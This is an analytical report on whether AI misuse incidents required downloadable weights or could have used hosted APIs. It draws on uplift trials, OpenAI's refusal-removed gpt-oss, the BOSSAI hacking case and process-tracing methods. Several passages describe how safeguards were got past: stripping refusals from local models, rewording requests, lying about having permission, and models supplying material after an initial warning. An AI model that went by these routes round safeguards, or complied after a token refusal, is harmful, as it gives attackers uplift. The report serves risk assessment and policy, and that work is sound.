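Participants should resemble the actors the researchers are worried about. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear planning, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set a minimum and maximum level of knowledge for each subject. For chemistry, people needed at least one college course but could not have finished a degree. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. They also tried to spread experience with language models evenly across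 the groups. This matters because *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that people who knew little about security but a lot about AI achieved competitive scores, while people with moderate security knowledge and little AI experience solved few challenges.

The tasks must be safe, so researchers use proxies such as a simulated network or a harmless laboratory procedure. But a harmless task may not trigger the safeguards that the trial is meant to test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave a safety-trained model four sets of biology questions and found substantial refusals on only one. In a trial built on the other three, a safeguarded API would look almost as useful as a model with its safeguards removed. A provider could solve this by setting its safeguards to treat a harmless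 subject as forbidden during the trial. Participants would then face realistic refusals and bans without learning anything dangerous.

A short time limit puts the API group at a disadvantage, because refusals use up time and a patient criminal could keep trying for longer. Longer trials are expensive, though, and participants drop out. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording progress throughout the trial. If the API group is still catching up when time runs out, researchers should not conclude that its members would have failed with more time.

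Participants will know whether they have AI, but researchers can give the three AI groups the same chat window and hide the models' names. Frequent refusals may still reveal which group someone is in. Graders can remain unaware throughout of who was in which group. In the laboratory trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before anyone assessed them.

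Researchers should choose the outcome measures in advance, based on an explicit account of how the harm would happen, as *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends. For the clinic extortion, these might include the number of usable letters, the time taken to write them and the time before a provider closed the account. The task also has to be hard enough for AI help to make a measurable difference. In the paper's pilot study, volunteers without AI completed most of the procedure, which left little room for improvement.

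### People who switch tools

Participants in the search group can use a chatbot at home, and those in the API group can download a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns about such after-hours use and about AI answers built into search engines. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the search group's study computers, but 4 of the group's 76 members still reported using them occasionally.

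When people in the API group switch to downloaded models, the two groups' success rates move closer together. Suppose 12% of people succeed with the weights and 3% with an API, but a third of the API group secretly use downloaded models and succeed as often as the weights group. The API group's success rate rises to 6%. The ratio of the two success rates falls from 4 to 2, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

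Researchers should normally analyse everyone in the group to which they were assigned, including people who switched or dropped out, because the groups may no longer be comparable if those who broke the rules are excluded. In the laboratory trial, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the search group succeeded at growing cells, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025), though this result may partly reflect which participants kept attending.

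A trial that tests the effect of access should let the API group switch between any services that would exist in the chosen counterfactual, because an actor banned by one provider can try another. Researchers should record each switch. A second version of the trial could restrict each participant to one tool to measure the effect of the tool itself.

### How many people the trial needs

The required number depends on how far apart the success rates are. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula for the number of people in each is

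n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₁ is the success rate with the weights, p₀ is the rate with API access and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if there were no real difference, the trial would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The last column applies a stricter significance level, for researchers who make three comparisons and want to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%.

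| Success with weights | Success with API access | People per group | People per group with three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9% | About 1,640 | About 2,190 |
| 12% | 6% | About 355 | About 475 |
| 12% | 3% | About 135 | About 180 |

Four groups of 1,640 would require 6,560 people, about twelve times as many as Gupta and colleagues had. An easier task would reduce the number. Success rates of 60% and 45% have the same ratio as 12% and 9%, but would require only 175 people per group. But an easier task may no longer resemble the crime.

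Detecting a difference also takes fewer people than measuring it well. Suppose a trial with 135 people per group ends with 16 successes in the weights group and 4 in the API group. The ratio is 4, but its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 12, so the trial would not establish that the weights more than doubled the chance of success. The lower bound on the probability of necessity could be anything from about 0.27 to 0.91.

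Researchers can also badly misjudge success rates when planning a trial. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the search group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the main sequence of tasks, but the actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

### OpenAI's retrained gpt-oss

The study that comes closest to comparing weights with API access had no human participants. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger gpt-oss model, before its release in August 2025 to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, relevant training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests and then tried to make it as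 capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

OpenAI's researchers compared the results with o3, the company's closed model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In biology they used a version of o3 that did not refuse, to represent what an attacker might get by defeating its safeguards. In cybersecurity they used the ordinary o3, because it refused only 0.7% of the tasks.

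On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. In separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It scored below o3 on cybersecurity tests, where retraining helped little, partly because the original gpt-oss had never refused those tasks. No model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints.

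According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study suggests that in August 2025, someone who could get past o3's safeguards would have gained little capability by retraining gpt-oss instead. It does not show how many people could get past the safeguards, because the biology comparison assumed that the attacker had already done so. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they retrained only gpt-oss, so their comparison with three other open-weight models underestimated what an attacker could do with those three.

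These scores are out of date because developers have since released much stronger open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. An investigator could still cite the study for an incident in late 2025, but not as evidence that today's open-weight models add little.

### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on offensive cybersecurity. Moonshot had launched the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported the results on 23 July, so they describe the hosted model.

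| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Exploits that achieved full code execution, out of 41 | Not reported | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in 1 of 10 attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in 6 and 7. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for Kimi K3's success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

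UK AISI and CAISI measured the full capability of the American models by turning off their system-level safeguards, which were on for ordinary customers. The results therefore show that the closed models could do more, but not that an attacker with a normal account would have got more from them.

Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations, so, as with GLM-5.2, an actor would probably have gained little by removing them. The hosted version was also available before the weights. Similarly, DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task but complied when testers tried again, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months*.

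### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a nonprofit that also tracks incidents of terrorist AI use, measured more directly how often models comply with harmful requests. For *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026), it sent almost 2,500 requests to 27 models, 23 open-weight and 4 closed. The requests covered 26 of about 150 kinds of terrorist misuse. Each model got one chance to answer each request, with no follow-up.

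The models refused fully in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal or warning and then supplied the material anyway. Two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, and Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not explain the results. An unaltered open-weight model may therefore refuse as reliably as some closed ones, in which case an actor would gain more from removing its safeguards.

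To check whether the answers were also useful, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to collect what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded the model's answers against the results. About a third of the answers went usefully beyond the search results. This baseline is better than none, but it only compares texts, and nobody tested whether a person with the model's answer would get further than one with the search results.

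The benchmark counted only first answers, so it probably also understates what a persistent person could get from a closed model. Across the models, changing only the stated reason for a request raised compliance from 17% to 42%. For someone who keeps trying, the gap between the stripped models and the rest is probably smaller than the benchmark found.

### The novice trials

Trials with people have produced mixed results. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest cybersecurity trial covered here. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to run the trial, which took place between September 2025 and January 2026.

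| Trial | Participants | Groups | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Search; search plus closed models | 6.6% and 5.2% completed the main sequence; ratio 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 biology novices | Internet without AI; several language models | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%; odds ratio 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
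| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people, from novices to technical users | No AI; closed models | On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 points for novices and 5 for technical users; estimates for whole attacks were mostly not significant |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Search; a model before its release; search, then the model | Material uplift in radiological planning only |

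None of these trials compared access routes, and they differed in how they treated safeguards. Hong and colleagues used hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off, which ordinary customers could not do. Their AI group therefore had access somewhere between a safeguarded API and a model with its safeguards removed. In the RAND trial, half the people with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. Comparing the two trials would not isolate the effect of safeguards, because one group was growing cells and the other was attacking computers.

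Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, which suggests that hosted models were usable for the study's questions. However, the researchers used language models to classify what participants wrote, so the figure includes people who never mentioned safeguards. The trial was not fully randomised. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order, while the other 47 worked under one condition each. The reported 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracy rates, 17% to 5%, is about 3.4.

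The biology results differ partly because the tasks differed. Zhang and colleagues set written and computer-based problems, for which a model can often supply the answer. Participants in the laboratory trial had to handle equipment and living cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues did find signs of a benefit when they pooled the laboratory tasks after the trial. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small harm and a considerable benefit.

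Gupta and colleagues had the strictest definition of success, counting uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, both for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an earlier plan. Radiological planning met this standard, and Amazon, the model's developer, added protections until it no longer did. Some of the improvement in the revised plans could have come from the extra day's work, because people in the search group did not return for a second day to revise their plans without AI.

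### From volunteers to a real actor

An investigator applying a trial result to one actor has to consider how that person differs from the volunteers. Skill can change the result a great deal, so an average over novices and technical users can be wrong for both. In the RAND trial, the estimated benefit on the easiest attack was more than three times as large for novices as for technical users, though the estimates were uncertain.

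Persistence probably makes an API more useful to a real offender than to a trial volunteer. A volunteer may give up after a few refusals, whereas an extortionist who expects to make money can keep rewording requests and opening accounts. But a criminal, unlike a volunteer, has reason to fear the provider's logs, and may avoid a hosted model or use it so cautiously that it is less helpful. A trial could therefore understate or overstate what the actor would have achieved through an API, and recruiting more volunteers would not correct either error.

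Developers sometimes avoid the problem of finding representative volunteers by using expert red teams, which try to cause the harm in a controlled setting. The argument is that if experts with plenty of time and money cannot do something with a model, a typical criminal cannot either. This is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release a model, and the gpt-oss study used the same logic. Hong and colleagues likewise caution against treating their results with novices as a worst-case estimate.

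But a limit on what anyone can do with the weights doesn't limit how much the weights add over API access. For example, experts might succeed 80% of the time with a model stripped of its safeguards and 78% with a safeguarded API, because they know how to work around a refusal. Novices might succeed 12% and 3% of the time. The weights would then add 2 percentage points for experts and 9 for novices, and a red team that reported only the experts' difference would miss the larger effect on novices.

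Investigators looking back at an incident would learn more from asking experts to reproduce the result with the safeguarded API than from estimating the most that people could achieve with the weights, because they already know that the actor succeeded. If the experts fail after a serious effort, a less skilled actor would very likely have failed too, which supports the claim that the actor needed something the API did not offer. If the experts succeed, investigators still have to judge whether the API would have been good enough for this actor.

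Either finding applies only to the models the experts used. In the RAND trial, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, even with eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, with little guidance and no expert prompting, for less than $20 in total. An investigator who relied on the RAND result for an incident in mid-2026 would have concluded that a novice could not have carried out these attacks through a hosted model, even though almost anyone able to install Claude Code could have done so.

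## Weighing the evidence in a single incident

Trials describe groups of people, but an investigator usually has one actor and the evidence that actor left behind. Political scientists have the same difficulty when they try to explain a single war or revolution, and many use a method called process tracing. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* describes it as drawing causal conclusions from diagnostic pieces of evidence, often arranged in chronological order. Evidence is diagnostic if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. Finding a model stripped of its safeguards on a suspect's laptop is only weak evidence that the suspect needed downloadable weights, since a suspect with several good alternatives might have downloaded one anyway.

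### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguished four kinds of test in 1997, and guides such as TASO's *Process tracing briefing* still use them. The tests differ in how much an investigator learns when a claim passes and when it fails. The table applies them to the claim that the extortionist in the clinic case needed a local copy of Heron to write the letters.

| Test | If the claim passes | If it fails | A finding for the claim | A finding against it |
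|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Gains a little | Loses a little | The extortionist complained online about refusals | The extortionist paid for three hosted accounts |
| Hoop | Remains possible | Almost ruled out | The local copy wrote the letters | A provider's log shows that a hosted model wrote them |
| Smoking gun | Strongly supported | Loses a little | Weeks of failed attempts on every kind of hosted service, then success with the local copy in an evening | The extortionist had written equally good letters through a hosted model a month earlier |
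| Doubly decisive | Confirmed | Ruled out | In a complete replay, no alternative can do the job | In the same replay, one alternative does it |

The finding against the claim in the smoking-gun row is itself a smoking gun for the opposite claim. Investigators who merely find no record of failed attempts learn little, because the extortionist may never have tried a hosted model.

BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* calls the last test "doubly definitive" and warns that evaluators rarely have such evidence. Real replays are too incomplete to qualify.

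The labels also depend on how far the investigator trusts the evidence. Mahoney points out that hoop and smoking-gun tests become straws in the wind when the evidence is in considerable doubt. For instance, the log of failed attempts is no longer a smoking gun if someone could have edited it.

### The BOSSAI case

Acronis' *BOSSAI*, which the security company published on 4 November 2026, describes an incident with much better evidence than most. Acronis found a server that a hacker in Taiwan was using to attack hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026), the server held more than 90,000 files, including the hacker's command history and conversations with AI agents. The hacker had 12 agents, used nine of them, and carried results from one to another by hand.

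Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit a vulnerability. The models Acronis calls "Chinese commercial open-source models" also refused, and their responses included lectures on cyber law. The operator then ran models stripped of their safeguards locally. These worked less well, lacked sufficient computing power and made many mistakes.

Acronis does not say in its summary whether the operator used the Chinese models through a host or ran them locally. If the models were hosted, the refusals might have come from the host's filters, and another host might have served the same model without those filters. If the operator ran them locally, the refusals came from the models themselves, which would be better evidence that the operator needed altered weights.

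The agents got into, or collected data from, about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. The table combines The Hacker News' account with Reyes (2026), *Lone attacker's AI agents pulled Taipei dispatch records*.

| Target | Weakness or source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taipei's emergency dispatch system | The system's own API | Times, types and street-level locations of incidents in seven districts |
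| A supplier of fire-dispatch technology | A default password | Access to at least 18 database tables |
| A Taiwanese lender | SQL injection, an old way of making a website run database commands | Data from an account table |
| Three Thai universities | SQL injection | Data collected, after the agents had picked out 489 possible targets at 45 institutions |
| Mexican households | Government statistics, postal code lists and telecoms data | About 206,800 phone records with names and addresses |

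The agents also found a Taipei fire department platform that showed patients' heart readings and ambulance video without a login. Acronis refers to stolen medical data in its summary, but in its detailed account it says only that these records were exposed, as The Hacker News points out.

The attacking agents ran "almost entirely" on local stripped models, so a stripped model probably contributed to most of these results. But "almost" allows for exceptions, and The Hacker News does not identify the model used in any particular breach. To show that a stripped model was used to retrieve the Taipei records, an investigator would need the conversation in which an agent retrieved them and the setting that identifies that agent's model.

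Taiwanese authorities announced a criminal case twelve days after Acronis published its report. 張 (2026), in *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體*, reports the Investigation Bureau's allegation that three hackers built BOSSAI and had used it since April to steal records of cardiac arrests. They allegedly sold the records to funeral businesses, which could approach the families before their competitors. The alleged victims were the National Fire Agency and the fire department of Taoyuan, a different city. Acronis' researchers recorded only failed attempts to guess logins at the national agency's portal, but they watched the operation for 12 days and may have missed a successful intrusion. Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* cautions that Acronis' findings do not prove that the three suspects took part in every attack Acronis describes, and the case is still under investigation.

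### What the refusals show

Suppose the claim is that the operator would not have obtained the Taipei dispatch records without a local copy of a model. The claim must first pass a hoop test, which requires that a local model did the relevant work. One very probably did, though only the agent's conversation could settle the question.

The refusals are the most valuable evidence. In most incidents, including the Unit 42 case, investigators have to guess why an actor chose a particular model. Acronis had records of the operator asking commercial models for offensive help, failing to get it and switching to local models. The operator also kept using the local models even though they performed badly, whereas someone with a free choice would presumably have gone back to a better model.

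*Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models*, by the security company Tracebit, reports 82 simulated attacks on a cloud network using the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B and stripped versions of it. The original gained administrator access in 20.5% of its runs and the stripped versions in 2.3%, though with so few runs the exact gap is uncertain. The result supports Acronis' description of weak local models, but it also suggests that an attacker may not need a stripped model, because the original carried out the attacks with its refusals intact. Replaying the BOSSAI operator's requests would test whether the original would have accepted those too.

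The refusals are close to conclusive evidence that the operator needed downloadable weights, but they cover only the hosted models the operator tried. Hosted models that refused less were on sale in 2026, including DeepSeek's, GLM-5.2 and, from 31 August, Abliteration's version of GLM-5.3 with refusals removed. Which of these the operator could have used instead depends on the date of each breach.

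The operator may also have given up early on the commercial models. Several asked for proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator provided none. Acronis says it is not clear how they would have responded to a forged letter of authorisation. In the 2025 espionage campaign, lies had persuaded Claude to help, at least until Anthropic banned the accounts. A model's refusal to help one person is therefore weak evidence that it would have refused someone more deceitful.

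If a complete command history from the server showed no sign of a hosted stripped model, that would suggest that the operator never tried one from that machine, but not that the service would have refused. TASO's briefing, drawing on Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, compares this kind of problem to feeling for change in a pocket. Finding nothing is strong evidence that the pocket is empty, because a coin would have been easy to feel.

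The operator may not have needed AI at all for some of the breaches. Reyes observes that the successes came from default credentials, exposed systems and SQL injection rather than new techniques. A competent hacker could have exploited any of these by hand or with ordinary software. Attacking hundreds of organisations that way would have taken one person far longer, so the agents may have mattered more for the scale of the campaign than for any single theft.

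In the criminal case, whether the incident required downloadable weights depends on how the harm is described. 詹 (2026), in *非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊*, reports that a funeral operator allegedly also bought radios programmed to pick up the fire service's frequencies. If the harm is that funeral businesses reached grieving families first, the buyers had a second source of information that required no model. But radios could not have supplied a database of past incidents or anything from a university in Thailand.

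### Updating a probability

Process tracers increasingly connect these tests to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Bennett (2015) treats hoop and smoking-gun tests as Bayesian-inspired ways of weighing evidence. In the form that is easiest to use, the rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if weights were needed) / P(evidence if they were not)

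The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1 is useless however striking it looks.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates for BOSSAI. Imagine 100 incidents in which a hacker ran a local model, and suppose the hacker needed the weights in 20 of them. That 20% is the prior, the probability before the investigator considers the evidence in a particular case. Suppose also that a record of refusals followed by a switch to a local model appears in 80% of the incidents where the weights were needed and 20% of the others, making it four times as likely when the weights were needed. It would then appear in 16 of the 20 incidents and 16 of the other 80, so an investigator who finds it should raise the probability to 16 in 32, or 50%.

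A second finding is that the breach relied on a default password. Suppose this happens in 30% of the incidents where the weights were needed and in 60% of the rest. Of the 32 incidents still under consideration, about 4.8 that needed the weights and 9.6 that didn't would have both features. The probability that this incident needed the weights falls to 4.8/14.4, or 33%.

The same two findings lead to very different conclusions from different starting points.

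| Prior | After the refusals | After the default password |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 10% |
| 20% | 50% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 67% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |

The evidence doubles the odds, both for someone who already believed that most such hackers need the weights and for a sceptic. It is too weak to change either person's mind, so they would still disagree.

No survey gives the right prior probability that an incident required downloadable weights. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs that Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' machines running tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The logs show that attackers use hosted AI, which is a reason not to set the prior too high. But Talos was studying cloud-based AI, so its logs can't show what share of attackers use local models, let alone what share need them. An investigator who bases the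 prior on people who ran stripped models must not count the stripped model again as evidence.

The easiest mistake in the calculation is to treat related findings as independent. Suppose five commercial models refused the operator, and an investigator gives each refusal a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying the ratios gives 1,024, which raises a prior probability of 20% to 99.6%. But the models probably refused for much the same reason, namely that the operator asked for an attack without offering proof of permission. After the first refusal, the other four were likely whether or not the operator needed the weights. The combined ratio for all five might therefore be only slightly above 4.

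Likelihood ratios also show how the tests differ. Suppose a claim passes a hoop test 99% of the time if it is true and 50% of the time if it is false. Passing roughly doubles the odds that the claim is true, while failing divides them by 50. For a smoking-gun test, the figures might be 20% and 1%. Passing then multiplies the odds by 20, but failing reduces them by only about a fifth.

### Competing hypotheses

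The hypothesis that the operator did not need the weights covers several different explanations, and a single probability does not show how much each contributes to it. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), by CIA veteran Richards Heuer, proposes a table for comparing explanations. The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, then judges each piece of evidence against every hypothesis. The best hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it. Heuer preferred this to counting the evidence in favour, because much of that evidence usually fits the other hypotheses too.

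For the Taipei records, a plus sign marks evidence an investigator would expect if the hypothesis were true, a minus sign marks evidence that would then be surprising, and a zero marks evidence that makes little difference.

| Evidence | Needed a local copy | Overlooked a hosted route | Could have managed without AI | Preferred local models anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial models refused before the operator changed to local ones | + | + | 0 | − |
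| The operator kept using local models that worked badly | + | + | − | 0 |
| More willing hosted models were on sale | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| The known weaknesses were simple | − | 0 | + | 0 |

The overlooked route fits the evidence best because it is the only hypothesis with no minus sign. The refusals cannot distinguish it from genuine need, although they seem persuasive by themselves. The third row can, but only if those hosted models would have accepted this operator's requests. If a replay showed that they refused, the plus and the minus in that row would swap places.

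Heuer's table works best when only one hypothesis can be true, but several could be true here. The operator might have overlooked a hosted service and also liked the privacy of a local model. *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier’s 2011 Process Tracing Article* credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can also coincide, fit together or include one another. An investigator should therefore ask whether accepting one hypothesis requires rejecting another.

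The table is probably most useful for letting other people see and dispute each judgement. It may not make the judgements more accurate. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, gave a probability problem to analysts trained in Heuer's method and to untrained colleagues, and the untrained group did slightly better.

### Confidence and degrees of attribution

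American intelligence analysts separate how likely something is from how good the evidence for it is. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, "unlikely" means a probability of 20 to 45% and "likely" means 55 to 80%. They rate their confidence as low, moderate or high, according to the quality of their information and reasoning. The directive forbids them to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

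An investigator who arrived at the illustrative 33% could write that the operator is unlikely to have needed a local copy, then add in a second sentence that confidence is low because nobody has replayed the requests on the hosted models that refuse less often. One successful replay could make the conclusion much firmer, even though the wording would change to "very unlikely" at most.

A finding held with high confidence can still be wrong, or cover less than readers assume. Acronis' researchers were highly confident that the attacker was one person in Hualien City. The Investigation Bureau named three suspects, and officers searched homes in Hualien, Kaohsiung and Taoyuan. Both accounts could be right if one person ran the agents and the others had different roles, but a reader who took "one person" to describe the whole scheme would have been misled.

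*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, 2015) made a broader case for graded findings. It described attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty, at a time when people tended to treat it as a technical problem that was either solved or not. The process has three levels: tactical (how the attack worked), operational (what happened overall) and strategic (who was responsible and why). Investigators rely mostly on technical evidence at the tactical level, while political judgement has more influence at the strategic level. How far they get depends on their skill, their time and the attacker's mistakes.

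Rating confidence in each claim separately works as well for claims about model weights as for claims about who carried out an attack. In the BOSSAI case, a report can express high confidence that the attacking agents used local stripped models, moderate confidence that one of those models retrieved the Taipei records, and low confidence about whether a hosted model would have done so. If the report gives only one overall confidence level, readers will tend to be as certain about what a hosted model would have done as they are about the forensic evidence.

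### The objection that the numbers are false precision

Critics of this approach argue that a figure such as 33% makes a guess look like a measurement. Nobody counted 100 comparable incidents, and another investigator could have chosen different likelihood ratios. Courts in particular have been wary of letting juries multiply invented probabilities.

An assessment without numbers still rests on guesses, though. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. If they had written down numbers, they would have discovered the disagreement before publishing.

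There is also evidence that fine distinctions can carry information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, examined several hundred thousand forecasts of world events and found that rounding them into a few broad categories made them less accurate. But that finding doesn't transfer easily to misuse cases. Forecasters can learn from their errors because they see how events turn out. Nobody will ever observe what the BOSSAI operator would have done without local models, so an investigator could be badly calibrated and never find out.

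The objection is therefore a good reason to report ranges and show the working. With priors between 5% and 50%, the two illustrative findings give a probability of between 10% and 67% that the incident required downloadable weights. That range includes 50%, so an investigator could not say whether it probably did. A range of 60% to 90% would support saying that it probably did, even though the exact figure would still be a guess. In court, it may be better to leave out the arithmetic and explain which assumptions the conclusion depends on.

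### Graded verdicts

A short scale of verdicts is more useful than a percentage for most purposes, if each verdict has a minimum standard of evidence. The verdicts below concern what the actor needed. If the actor used a host that did not develop the model, the investigator should add a separate verdict on whether the host needed the weights.

| Verdict | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Route unknown | Something identifies the model, but nothing reliable shows where it ran |
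| Weights not used | Provider logs, or reliable records from the actor's own files, connect every harmful step that used AI to a hosted model |
| Weights used, need not assessed | A transcript or matching output connects a local copy to the harm, but nobody has examined the alternatives |
| Weights used but not needed | A specific alternative was available and affordable on the date, the actor knew of it, and it does the same job in a replay or did it for the actor before |
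| Weights changed the scale, speed or concealment | The harm would have happened anyway, but a documented comparison with hosted access shows a difference large enough to matter |
| Routes tried had failed | Dated records show refusals or bans for the same task before the actor changed to a local copy, but other plausible routes remain untested |
| No other route found after testing | Investigators have listed the alternatives of that date and tried each one with enough attempts, varied wording and the safeguards of the time, or have provider records that serve the same purpose |

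The verdicts are only roughly in order of increasing support for the claim. "Weights used but not needed" takes more work to establish than "routes tried had failed", because it needs a positive demonstration, while the latter needs only the actor's own records. An investigator should also be able to give different verdicts for different parts of an incident, since an actor may have used a hosted model to write the software and a local one to attack.

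The BOSSAI campaign's offensive work fits the verdict "routes tried had failed". The Taipei theft can be given the same verdict once someone confirms from the agents' conversations that a local model retrieved the records. To justify the highest verdict, investigators would have to replay those conversations on DeepSeek's API, on hosted versions of GLM and on a hosted stripped model, each as it was on the day of the theft. They would also need to find out from the commercial providers how their models and account monitoring would have treated a customer who lied about having permission. If one of those services would have done the work at a price the operator could afford, the verdict would fall to "weights used but not needed", unless the operator had no way of knowing about that service.

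## Recording the finding in incident databases

Most people who cite an incident rely on a short database entry, or on a total compiled from many entries, and never read the investigation behind it. An investigator may carefully establish whether the misuse required downloadable weights, but the main databases have no field for that finding, or even for how the actor accessed the model.

### Fields and coders

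The AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm involving AI, from court filings to local news. In 2024 it held over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Human editors write the entries, following rules that Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*. Each entry has a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. It also lists the alleged developers, the deployers (whoever used the system), the harmed parties and the "implicated systems", where a model's name belongs. The core fields don't cover the model's version, how it was accessed or whether it was altered, so these details appear only if an editor mentions them.

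The editors normally include an incident only if the harm would probably not have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. This but-for test applies to the whole AI system, not just the downloadable weights. The clinic extortion would pass whether the extortionist used a local copy of Heron or a website, so readers could not tell from its presence in the database whether the crime needed the weights.

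Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) coded some of the same incidents in more detail. Two coders classified each one independently, and colleagues reviewed their work. Using the AI Incident Database's codebook, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, the coders recorded whether the technology could be "directly and clearly linked" to the harm, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". They entered details of the model in a free-text description. The codebook gives no figure for how often the two coders agreed. CSET covered nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped.

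MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. The company Arcola AI built and runs the system, which classifies each incident by type of risk, severity of harm and whether somebody caused it on purpose, among other things, but has no category for the access route. According to MIT, the classifier agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT has not yet published the article with the figures, and the comparison is reassuring only if the experts agree well.

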